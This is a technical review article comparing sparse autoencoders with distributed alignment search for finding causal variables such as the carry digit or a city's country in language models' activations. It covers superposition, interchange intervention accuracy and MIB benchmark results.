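# Can an unsupervised dictionary match supervised subspace search in a language model?

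## Directions, subspaces and dictionaries in a language model

A language model computes a long series of internal vectors to produce each word, and interpretability researchers try to work out which quantities those vectors represent. In a supervised search, the researcher chooses a quantity in advance, such as the carry digit in an addition or the grammatical number of a subject, and uses examples of it to find the part of the vector that represents it. In an unsupervised search, the researcher doesn't choose a quantity and instead trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks each vector into a few components from a large learned list. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a leading supervised method, generally locates chosen quantities more accurately than SAEs do on existing benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is due to the limits of current SAEs or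 to training them without specifying the target quantity.

### Activations and directions

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it has a vector called the activation. In BERT, a small early model, an activation has 768 numbers; in larger models it has several thousand. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) point out in *CausalGym* that anything in the input that affects the output must therefore be present in the residual stream at every layer, at one token or another. This is why it makes sense to search a single layer.

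A quantity in a language model can lie along a single coordinate of an activation (loosely, a neuron) or along a direction that mixes many coordinates. If a is a vector of length one and h is the activation, the dot product a·h gives the amount of h along a. In word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two. Some quantities seem to need more than a line. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe experiments in which the days of the week lie on a circle within a plane, though they add that the interpretation is contested.

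Behind most of this work stands the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, has its own direction w, and that the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the value f of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a mechanical reason to expect models to represent features as directions. A layer mostly multiplies its input by a matrix, and one such multiplication can pick out a feature that has its own direction. Features stored in other formats would take several layers to decode.

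### Superposition

A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. It can do this through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions and therefore interfere somewhat with one another.

Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have much more room than a plane, because the number of directions that are almost at right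 angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other, and Shi and colleagues work out a case small enough to do by hand. They store two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout treats a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It fails only when both features are on and cancel, which happens with probability p². It misses p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 1% when p is 0.01. A purely linear readout recovers at most half the variance, however rare the features are. A linear method can therefore score badly on a feature that is present and easy to recover with a nonlinear one.

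Telling features apart here depends on sparsity, and it can fail when too many are active at once. For example, if three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and are all equally active, they sum to zero. That is the same activation as when all three are off, so no readout can distinguish the two cases.

Superposition explains why researchers abandoned simpler unsupervised tools. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, returns at most m directions, too few if the features outnumber the dimensions. Superposition is also one possible explanation of why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but such responses alone are weak evidence for it. If two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

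### The sparse autoencoder

Given only a large number of activations, a sparse autoencoder looks for a list of directions such that each activation is the sum of a few of them. The list is called the dictionary, and its directions are called atoms. Each atom belongs to a latent, a unit with its own activity level on each input.

The researcher first runs the language model over a large body of text and collects the activations x at one layer. An encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix E and adds a bias b, which yields one number per latent, usually many times more numbers than x had. A sparsifier σ then sets most of them to zero. Finally a decoder multiplies the survivors by a matrix D, whose columns are the atoms, and adds another bias:

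z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts E, b, D and c to reduce a loss whose general form Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write as a reconstruction error plus a sparsity term, with an optional extra term to help training along:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the first.

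Designs differ mainly in σ and S. The original design uses the ReLU function for σ, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the L1 penalty for S, which is the sum of the latents' activity levels. L1 is easy to train with, but it penalizes the size of each activity level as well as the number of active latents, so the trained levels are too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, instead use TopK for σ, which keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. At most k latents can then be active, so the sparsity penalty is unnecessary and the main loss is just the reconstruction error.

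JumpReLU, designed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each latent its own threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty S is the number of active latents (the L0 penalty). A small change to a threshold usually leaves this number unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient. Training therefore estimates how the average loss changes with the threshold, using the inputs that fall close to it.

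These dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the latents were "dead", meaning they never activated. A low loss is only a proxy for what researchers want, however. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its atoms were spread over the whole space, but it would reveal no structure.

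The dictionary's training loss contains only the activation, its reconstruction and the latents. It has no term for a target variable, such as the carry digit, or for how the language model later uses the activation. Such a loss is an activation-only objective. People attach meanings to the latents afterwards, often by looking at the texts on which each one is active.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method's choice of sparsifier involves an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, while TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. Two training runs on the same data can also end with different dictionaries, which is the starting point for *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos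 and Locatello, 2026).

### Causal models and interchange interventions

To test whether a subspace carries a variable, we need to specify what that variable is supposed to do, and we can do this with a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and fixes the variable at a chosen value.

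*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the schoolbook procedure for adding two-digit numbers as a causal model. The model splits the inputs into tens digits and ones digits. The carry is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the ones digits' sum, and the digits before it are the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

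With 17 + 25 as the base input, the ones digits sum to 12, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The tens digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 42. With 30 + 47 as the counterfactual input, the ones digits sum to 7, so the carry is 0. An interchange intervention on the carry runs the causal model on 17 + 25 but sets the carry to 0, its value for 30 + 47. The last digit is still 2, because it depends on 7 and 5, which have not changed. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted output is 32.

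To perform the same operation on the language model, we run it on both inputs and record the activation at the chosen layer and token. In the run on 17 + 25, we replace the part of the activation in the proposed carry subspace with the corresponding part from 30 + 47, leave the rest unchanged, and let the later layers finish. An answer of 32 is one piece of evidence for the subspace. An answer of 42 means that the swap failed to change the carry. Other answers suggest that the swap disturbed something else, such as a tens digit.

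Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such trials that come out as predicted. Write H(b, c) for the output of the causal model on base b with the target variable taken from counterfactual c, and N(b, c) for the output of the language model after the matching swap. Over a set P of pairs,

IIA = (1/|P|) × Σ 1{N(b, c) = H(b, c)}

where the sum runs over all pairs in P, and 1{…} equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they differ.

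The meaning of a score depends heavily on the pairs. If both inputs have the same carry, the causal model predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. Mueller and colleagues therefore use random pairs for only half of their addition set. In the other half, the two sums in each pair share their tens digits but differ in the carry, as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71 do, so the output has to change. They also discard every pair on which the language model gets either sum wrong, since a causal model of correct addition predicts nothing useful for those pairs.

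The carry example illustrates the test, but it is not an established fact about language models. Mueller and colleagues applied the search to two models and found at best faint signs of a carry variable.

### Distributed alignment search

The remaining problem is to find the subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to do this, and its smallest example shows why swapping neurons is not enough.

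Suppose a network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, which gives two hidden neurons, h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. It outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four input pairs. If the base input is (0, 1) and the counterfactual is (1, 1), replacing the base's first value with the counterfactual's should change the output to "true", since both inputs are then 1. Replacing only the neuron h₁ with its counterfactual value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". Rotating both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, replacing the first coordinate, and rotating the result forward again gives a total of 1.88 and the output "true", because the network represents the two inputs along separate directions, each 20 degrees from a neuron's axis.

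DAS learns the rotation from data. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The researcher fixes a causal model, a target variable within it, a layer and token position in the language model, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Training starts from a random orthogonal matrix R, which can turn vectors (or reflect them) without stretching them.
3. For each training pair, the program computes the activations h(b) and h(c) for the base and the counterfactual and multiplies both by R. It replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated counterfactual, then undoes the rotation.
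4. The language model continues from the altered activation. A cross-entropy loss measures how little probability its output gives to the answer that the causal model predicts.
5. Gradient descent changes R to reduce that loss, and leaves every weight of the language model as it was.

If A holds the first k rows of R, steps 3 to 5 amount to training A in the formula

h′ = h(b) + AᵀA(h(c) − h(b))

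and the k rows of A span the subspace that DAS proposes for the target variable.

If k equals the full width of the activation, the swap replaces the whole activation and doesn't isolate the variable. If k is too small, the swap may miss part of the variable. In one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments, on a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy at the best layer rose from 96% to 100% as they raised k from 64 to 256. With plain DAS, researchers have to try different values of k by hand. *Boundless DAS*, the variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size during training by adjusting a mask along with the rotation.

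A method trained to optimize the same measure used to evaluate it needs to be evaluated on fresh data. The tables in the original DAS paper report accuracy on the training pairs, so the 100% above shows that a fitting rotation exists for those pairs but is weaker evidence about new ones. Later studies test on separate data. Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples per task and test on 100 others. Mueller and colleagues provide separate sets for training, tuning and public testing, and keep another test set private. In one of their tasks, the model must identify which of two people receives an object, and the private set uses names and objects that appear in neither the public training set nor the public test set.

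### Linear probes, prediction and control

A linear probe is a simpler and older supervised tool. The researcher labels a set of activations with the value of the target variable and fits a linear classifier to them. For a variable with two values, the classifier computes a·h + b and turns the result into a probability. The vector a is a direction in activation space, so a probe, like DAS with k = 1, gives a candidate line.

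The probe and DAS are trained on different objectives. The probe's loss is −log q(y | h), where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. It can be computed from the activation h and the label, without running the rest of the language model. The DAS loss is −log p(y′ | b, c), where p is the language model's output probability after the swap and y′ is the answer the causal model predicts. Computing it requires running all the later layers.

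A probe is trained to find a direction that predicts the variable, while DAS is trained to find one that controls the output. These directions can differ. Suppose an activation records in two places whether the subject of a sentence is plural. One record is clean but unused by later layers, and the form of the verb depends on the other, which is noisy. A probe will put most of its weight on the clean record because plurality is easier to predict from it. Swapping along that record doesn't change the output, so it doesn't improve the DAS objective.

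Arora and colleagues compared the two methods by applying the same one-dimensional swap to both directions on 29 grammatical tasks. They scored each direction by how far it shifted the log odds from the original answer towards the counterfactual one. In their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95 and the probe 3.42. Part of that lead came from DAS's flexibility, since it can also find directions that force arbitrary pairings of input and output. After they adjusted for this, the probe scored 3.79 and DAS 2.48. Control is the more demanding test of a direction, but a method that optimises for control can create some of the effect being measured.

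Trained networks also show mismatches between prediction and control. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model trained to count objects. In its middle layers, transplanting the activation at an object's position from one image to another could change the model's output count, even though a probe predicted the count poorly from such activations. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate at those positions, but transplanting the activations had no effect.

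Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found something similar in a language model, Gemma 2 9B. They took a probe for whether a statement is true and used a sparse autoencoder to split its direction into latents. They then ranked the latents twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 latents, though that is far more than chance would give. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing a random set flipped 1%.

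A sparse autoencoder is trained without the goal of predicting or controlling a chosen variable, and researchers dispute whether it can still match DAS. Sceptics argue that because its loss has no term for the model's behaviour, training can't favour the subspace the model uses over another that compresses the activations equally well, so more latents and more data offer no assurance of matching DAS. Defenders answer that the variables a model computes with should leave sparse, regular traces in its activations. They cite Gao and colleagues, who saw their quality measures generally improve with dictionary size, and Nelson and colleagues, who made training more stable with modest changes. They add that DAS can find only the variables somebody has already thought to name.

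## What it would mean for a dictionary to match supervised search

People who ask whether a dictionary can match DAS often mean different comparisons. Some allow no labels for the target variable, while others use labels to select latents or even recombine them. They also disagree about which training methods count as unsupervised, and about whether a good dictionary should contain every variable a person could name.

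### What labels may do after training

The strictest comparison is label-free matching, in which nobody uses labels for the target variable, even after training. A researcher who wants the carry digit has to search descriptions of the latents written by people or other language models. Supervised selection is easier because the researcher can use labels or counterfactual pairs to choose latents, as in MIB, but cannot change the atoms or their activity levels. Supervised fitting is easier still because the researcher also uses labels to set a weight for each chosen latent.

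Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied supervised fitting to 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between the two classes, kept the top k, and trained a linear probe on the activations of those k latents. They used k = 16 for interpretable probes and k = 128 for better performance.

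The rule for selecting latents can change how well the same dictionaries perform. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering a model's writing towards a concept, selected latents by their machine-written descriptions, and SAEs did worse on it than simple baselines. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead used labels to select latents in SAEs from the same public collection. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents whose activity predicted each tag, dropping those with little apparent influence on the output. The SAEs then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning used as a reference on AxBench, though prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, which AxBench did not, so labels may not explain the whole improvement.

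Supervised selection uses labels to set far less than DAS does. There are roughly 2¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 16 latents from a dictionary of 16,384, so the choice conveys at most about 180 bits. DAS uses labels to fit a subspace, and in Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, a 16-dimensional subspace (the size Mueller and colleagues used for the carry) has 16 × (2,304 − 16) = 36,608 adjustable real numbers. If a dictionary tied with DAS under supervised selection, it would have learned nearly everything needed to match DAS from training without labels.

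### Why the number of latents needs a limit

Without a limit on the number of latents, supervised fitting is trivial to pass. Suppose a dictionary is lossless, so that x = Dz + c for every activation x. A linear probe with direction a and offset b computes

a·x + b = a·(Dz + c) + b = (Dᵀa)·z + (a·c + b)

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the latents with weights Dᵀa, so every probe on the activation has an exact equivalent on the latents, regardless of the dictionary's atoms. A DAS swap also has an exact equivalent, because it adds AᵀA times the difference between two activations, and that difference is D times the difference between their latents.

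A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly without having learned anything. For example, it could have two latents for each of the 2,304 coordinates, one equal to the coordinate when it is positive and the other equal to its absolute value when it is negative. Supervised fitting on these 4,608 latents would also reproduce every linear probe.

Real dictionaries lose some information. Mueller and colleagues compensate by adding the base activation's reconstruction error back after each swap, but they never swap the error itself. If some of the target variable lies in the error, no choice of latents can change that part.

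Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, make a similar point about editing. Changing a model's behaviour is easy if the activation is a dense sum of random directions and you can alter many of them. They therefore measure both how many latents an edit changes and how large the edit is. But they allow a different set of latents for each prompt, which is more lenient than requiring one set that works on every input.

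The natural limit is the dimension of the subspace that DAS uses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares a new method with DAS, using the same dimension for both at each site, and includes a random subspace of that dimension as a baseline. *PLOT* (2026) sets a looser limit of 1,152 dimensions, half the width of the residual stream. A random baseline is especially useful there because a swap that large can replace much of the activation.

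Scoring a dictionary with a single limit on the number of latents can hide how widely it spreads a variable across them. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a physics model, avoids this by scoring single latents, then probes on the k most informative latents, and then a probe on the whole activation. The value of k at which the score levels off shows roughly how many latents the variable needs.

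### How much training can depend on the target

Mueller and colleagues call a method unsupervised if it builds its features without access to the causal model. Methods that meet this definition can still receive very different amounts of information about a target.

An objective that uses only activations from general text provides the least supervision, but the choice of text still matters. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying who receives an object, which is also in MIB. They trained some SAEs only on sentences from the task and others on general web text. The SAEs trained on task sentences allowed edits that changed fewer latents, though neither kind did as well as dictionaries built with labels. The task sentences had no labels, but whoever wrote them had already decided which variables would vary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe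 this as moving supervision from labelled datasets to the data and interactions that a method relies on.

Losses that use the language model's own outputs help somewhat more, since they favour directions that affect behaviour, but they don't single out a target. Unlabelled pairs of inputs can come much closer to singling one out. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that vary between the pairs, up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them. If someone builds the pairs by changing only the sentiment, they have effectively supplied the target.

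Tuning hyperparameters on labelled tests is the only one of these practices that uses labels for the target itself. It is tempting because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, reconstruction error and sparsity can't show which of several dictionaries has recovered the right variables. Picking the best of 64 dictionaries conveys at most 6 bits, far less than a well-aimed set of pairs could, but a few bits can matter when methods score almost the same. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that picking the best of many SAEs by test score could make SAEs seem to beat the baselines when they don't. They instead choose by validation score and report the result on a separate test set. This removes the bias from the reported score, but the choice of dictionary still depends on labels.

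### Every variable, or the ones the model uses

A claim that dictionaries can match DAS "in principle" is false for any dictionary of feasible size if it covers every target variable that anyone could specify. Suppose each variable lies along a single direction and is matched to a single dictionary atom. In 2,304 dimensions, at most one in 2¹¹⁵² directions lies within 45 degrees of a given atom. A dictionary would therefore need at least 2¹¹⁵² atoms to have one that close to every possible target, and 45 degrees is already a poor fit.

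It isn't clear that a dictionary should pass this test. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a search in Pythia 1B, a small language model, for a deliberately nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. The model handles gender and number competently, and there is strong reason to think it doesn't follow this rule, but the search still found features that fit it. A dictionary could leave out these features without omitting anything the model uses in its computation.

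The more useful reading covers only the variables the model itself uses, but it is harder to test because someone has to establish which variables those are. A high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't establish this, as the invented agreement rule shows, and human intuition may not help either. Mueller and colleagues note that a model's concepts may be unrelated to the ones a person would use on the same task. Makelov and colleagues accept that scoring a dictionary against human-chosen attributes could overlook a useful dictionary built on other concepts, but they defend the practice because these attributes are the ones people want to control.

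### Why the best subspace cannot lose on its own objective

Even for a variable the model does use, a dictionary faces a simple mathematical disadvantage. Fix a layer, a token position, a set of training pairs and a dimension k. Let L(S) be the DAS loss for swaps on a k-dimensional subspace S, and let S* be the subspace with the lowest loss. (One exists, because the loss varies continuously with S and the set of k-dimensional subspaces is closed and bounded.) For every k-dimensional subspace U,

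L(S*) ≤ L(U)

because U was one of the candidates when we picked the minimum. It makes no difference how anyone found U. If U is the span of k atoms from a dictionary, the most it can do is tie. Mueller and colleagues accordingly call it "not surprising" that DAS performs best in MIB, where it is the only method that learns its features with supervision from the causal model.

To match supervised search, the k dictionary atoms only have to span the right subspace, so each latent doesn't need to stand for one variable. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction, suggesting that steering may need only the subspace of a concept, while editing a piece of knowledge needs the individual components.

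The inequality concerns the exact minimum of a training loss, which DAS may not reach because gradient descent can stop short. That is one reason to report the best of three random starts, as Geiger and colleagues did. The minimum can also fit chance patterns in the training pairs. For the answer token in a multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues gave DAS half the dimensions of the activation. In Gemma 2 2B that means more than 1.3 million adjustable numbers, which they trained on about 300 examples. DAS still beat SAEs on separate test examples, so a flexible search doesn't always overfit badly.

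A dictionary can also outperform supervised search by allowing swaps that no subspace can make. An SAE's encoder applies a threshold, so swapping a latent's activity isn't the same as swapping everything along its atom. In Shi and colleagues' example, one number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two rare features. Suppose each feature is on with probability 0.01 and we want to swap only f₁. The only one-dimensional subspace is the whole line, so swapping along it also replaces f₂ and gives the wrong result on about 2% of random pairs. With one latent for the positive part of h and another for the negative part, swapping only the positive latent fails on about 0.03% of pairs.

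Supervised methods can use nonlinearity too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports two extensions of DAS that pass activations through a nonlinear function. For the continent on which a city lies, the simpler one raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 75% to 84% on private test data. The nonlinearity needs a limit, however, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any neural network with any algorithm. A perfect score with such maps would therefore give no information about the network. If a dictionary beats linear DAS by making nonlinear swaps, a fair comparison would give supervised search a similarly restricted form of nonlinearity.

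### The gap as a formula

For a given target variable, let J be the expected interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. At dimension k, define the gap as

G = best J(S) − best J(C)

where S ranges over all k-dimensional subspaces and C over all sets of k latents with linearly independent atoms. If swaps use only the span of the chosen atoms, G can't be negative, for the same reason as before. If they use the latents' own activity levels, it can.

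An experiment doesn't measure G directly. It compares the subspace that DAS happened to find with the latents that a selection procedure happened to choose. Let ε_D be the amount by which the DAS subspace falls short of the best subspace on new pairs, and ε_C the amount by which the chosen latents fall short of the best choice. The measured gap is then

M = G − ε_D + ε_C

The dictionary comes out ahead only if ε_D is greater than G + ε_C.

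*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which M is negative. Its unsupervised method, a mixture of factor analyzers, divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of local variation. With supervised selection of these components, the method beat DAS on the continent variable by 85.7% to 84.2% in Gemma 2 2B and by 81.6% to 81.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, but it trailed DAS on the other variables tested. In Gemma, using only the centres still gave 86% accuracy, which suggests that the method succeeded by recording which region an activation was in, and a linear subspace need not capture that. The margins are small. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* repeated one run of a different method three times, the scores spread by ±0.9 points. Shafran and colleagues also trained their mixture on the benchmark's own training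 inputs, which already vary the attributes in question.

Unlimited data and compute would remove most of ε_D and ε_C. A little of ε_D could remain, because DAS minimises cross-entropy and the subspace with the lowest cross-entropy may not have the highest accuracy. G could also change, since a dictionary trained on more text, or with more latents, gives the selection procedure different sets to choose from. So M could be large for today's public SAEs even if G would be small for some future dictionary. The question in principle is whether any unsupervised training method would bring G close to zero for the variables a model uses, with k held to the dimension that DAS needs.

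## The measured gap on causal variables

The most complete measurement of the gap comes from the causal variable track of MIB, in which Mueller and colleagues applied DAS, public SAEs and several simpler methods to the same variables in the same models. They tested SAEs on 16 combinations of variable and model. Averaged over layers, DAS scored highest on 15 of them. More surprisingly, the SAEs scored below the plain coordinates of the activation on all 16.

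### Variables and counterfactual pairs

Two of the benchmark's tasks use multiple-choice questions with four options. MCQA is a small set of artificial questions about the colours of objects, and ARC (Easy) is a much larger set of grade-school science questions. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise that a model first finds the right answer's position in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Their causal model therefore has two variables, the answer position and the answer letter.

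The counterfactual question changes the position of the right answer, the letters that label the options, or both. Suppose the base question lists the right answer fourth, under D, and the counterfactual lists it second, under N. Swapping the answer position should make the model answer B, the label of the base question's second option. Swapping the answer letter should make it answer N. If the swap has no effect, the model still answers D.

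The third task is two-digit addition, with the carry as its target. The fourth comes from RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity that a model stores together. MIB uses the part of RAVEL about cities, where the variables are a city's continent, country and language. If the base prompt is about Paris and the counterfactual is about Tokyo, swapping the country should change the model's answer about the country but not its answer about the language. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. The counterfactuals are either prompts about a different attribute or sentences from Wikipedia that mention a city. The Wikipedia sentences are harder, and DAS generally scored lower on them when it searched for the country in Gemma 2 2B.

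MIB also includes the task of identifying who receives an object, but it has no SAE scores there.

A swap that does nothing still passes some pairs, and the share varies by task. It passes about a third of the answer-position pairs, because the position stays the same when only the letters change. It passes almost none of the answer-letter pairs, about a quarter of the carry pairs and at least half of the RAVEL pairs. A score of 50% is therefore well above this baseline for the answer letter, but no better than it on RAVEL.

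### Desiderata-based masking

An SAE provides a fixed list of latents, and principal component analysis provides a fixed list of components. The activation's coordinates, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons, are a third fixed list. Mueller and colleagues choose which entries to swap using desiderata-based masking, a supervised method that learns one number between 0 and 1 for each entry. The desiderata are the outputs that the causal model predicts for the training pairs.

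1. The program computes the features z(b) and z(c) for the base and the counterfactual.
2. It mixes them, giving feature i the value (1 − mᵢ)zᵢ(b) + mᵢzᵢ(c), where mᵢ is the mask for that feature.
3. It converts the mixture back into an activation, and the later layers of the language model finish the run.
4. Gradient descent changes the masks to make the causal model's predicted answer more probable. The features and the language model stay as they were.

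Each mask mᵢ is the sigmoid of a trained number wᵢ divided by a temperature T, mᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/T)). During training, T falls from 1 towards 0.01. This pushes every mask close to 0 or 1, so by the end the program either swaps a feature or leaves it alone.

For an SAE with decoder matrix D, the whole operation amounts to

h′ = h(b) + D[m ∘ (z(c) − z(b))]

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For neurons, z is the activation itself and D is the identity matrix. The formula resembles the one for DAS, except that labels determine only m and can't change D.

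### The scores

Each cell below gives the interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best. The last column is a baseline that swaps the whole activation.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked principal components | Masked SAE latents | Whole activation |
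|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, ARC (Easy) | Gemma 2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Answer letter, ARC (Easy) | Gemma 2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Answer position, MCQA | Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
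| | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, MCQA | Gemma 2 2B | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Carry, addition | Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent, RAVEL | Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
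| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, RAVEL | Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language, RAVEL | Gemma 2 2B | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

On average, DAS leads the SAEs by 14 points. The lead is widest for the answer position, where it reaches 26 points in Gemma on MCQA. On RAVEL the lead is 8 to 11 points, but the range above the floor is also narrow there. For the country variable, the SAEs average 49% in Gemma and 50% in Llama, about the score of a swap that does nothing.

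The best-layer scores for the answer letter are not very informative, because the activation at the last token of the last layer contains the answer the model is about to give. Replacing the whole activation there transplants that answer and scores 100%. The answer position is a better test, because a successful swap has to change the position and keep the base question's letters. DAS could isolate the position in Gemma's middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the last token.

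On the carry in Gemma, the SAEs beat DAS by 1 point on average and by 9 at the best layer, but Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as "at chance", so this isn't a success for the dictionary. In Llama, DAS leads by 16 points, but it may have found something other than a carry. When two sums have the same tens digits but different carries, their answers also have different tens digits, so transplanting the answer's tens digit would pass all of these pairs. DAS did well on them in Llama's middle layers but failed completely on random pairs, where the carry and the answer's tens digit don't always change together. Mueller and colleagues conclude that it had probably found the answer's tens digit. The models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly, so neither result shows how well a dictionary recovers one.

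### What the comparison holds fixed

The methods in each row share a language model, layers, candidate token positions and pairs. All of them use the causal model as supervision, but only DAS learns its directions from it.

DAS and the SAE masks were not limited to the same number of dimensions. DAS had 16 dimensions for the answer position and the carry, an eighth of the activation's width for the RAVEL attributes, and half the width for the answer letter. The masks had no penalty on the number of features, so they could swap as many latents as lowered the training loss. MIB therefore doesn't impose the limit on k that a strict comparison needs, but the SAEs fell short of DAS even without that limit.

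The features also come from different data. The SAEs are from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, public collections trained on general text, while Mueller and colleagues computed the principal components from the benchmark's own examples. MCQA has only about 100 training examples, which seems to have hurt the principal components. They averaged 57% on the answer letter in Gemma, compared with 73% for the SAEs.

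In their discussion, Mueller and colleagues rank SAE latents below every method except swapping the whole activation, with MCQA as the main exception. The results in their table are slightly more favorable to SAEs. Averaged across layers, SAE latents beat principal components in 10 of the 16 rows, including all six on RAVEL, and lose in five. But the RAVEL margins are only 1 to 3 points, while the losses on ARC are 8 to 17 points.

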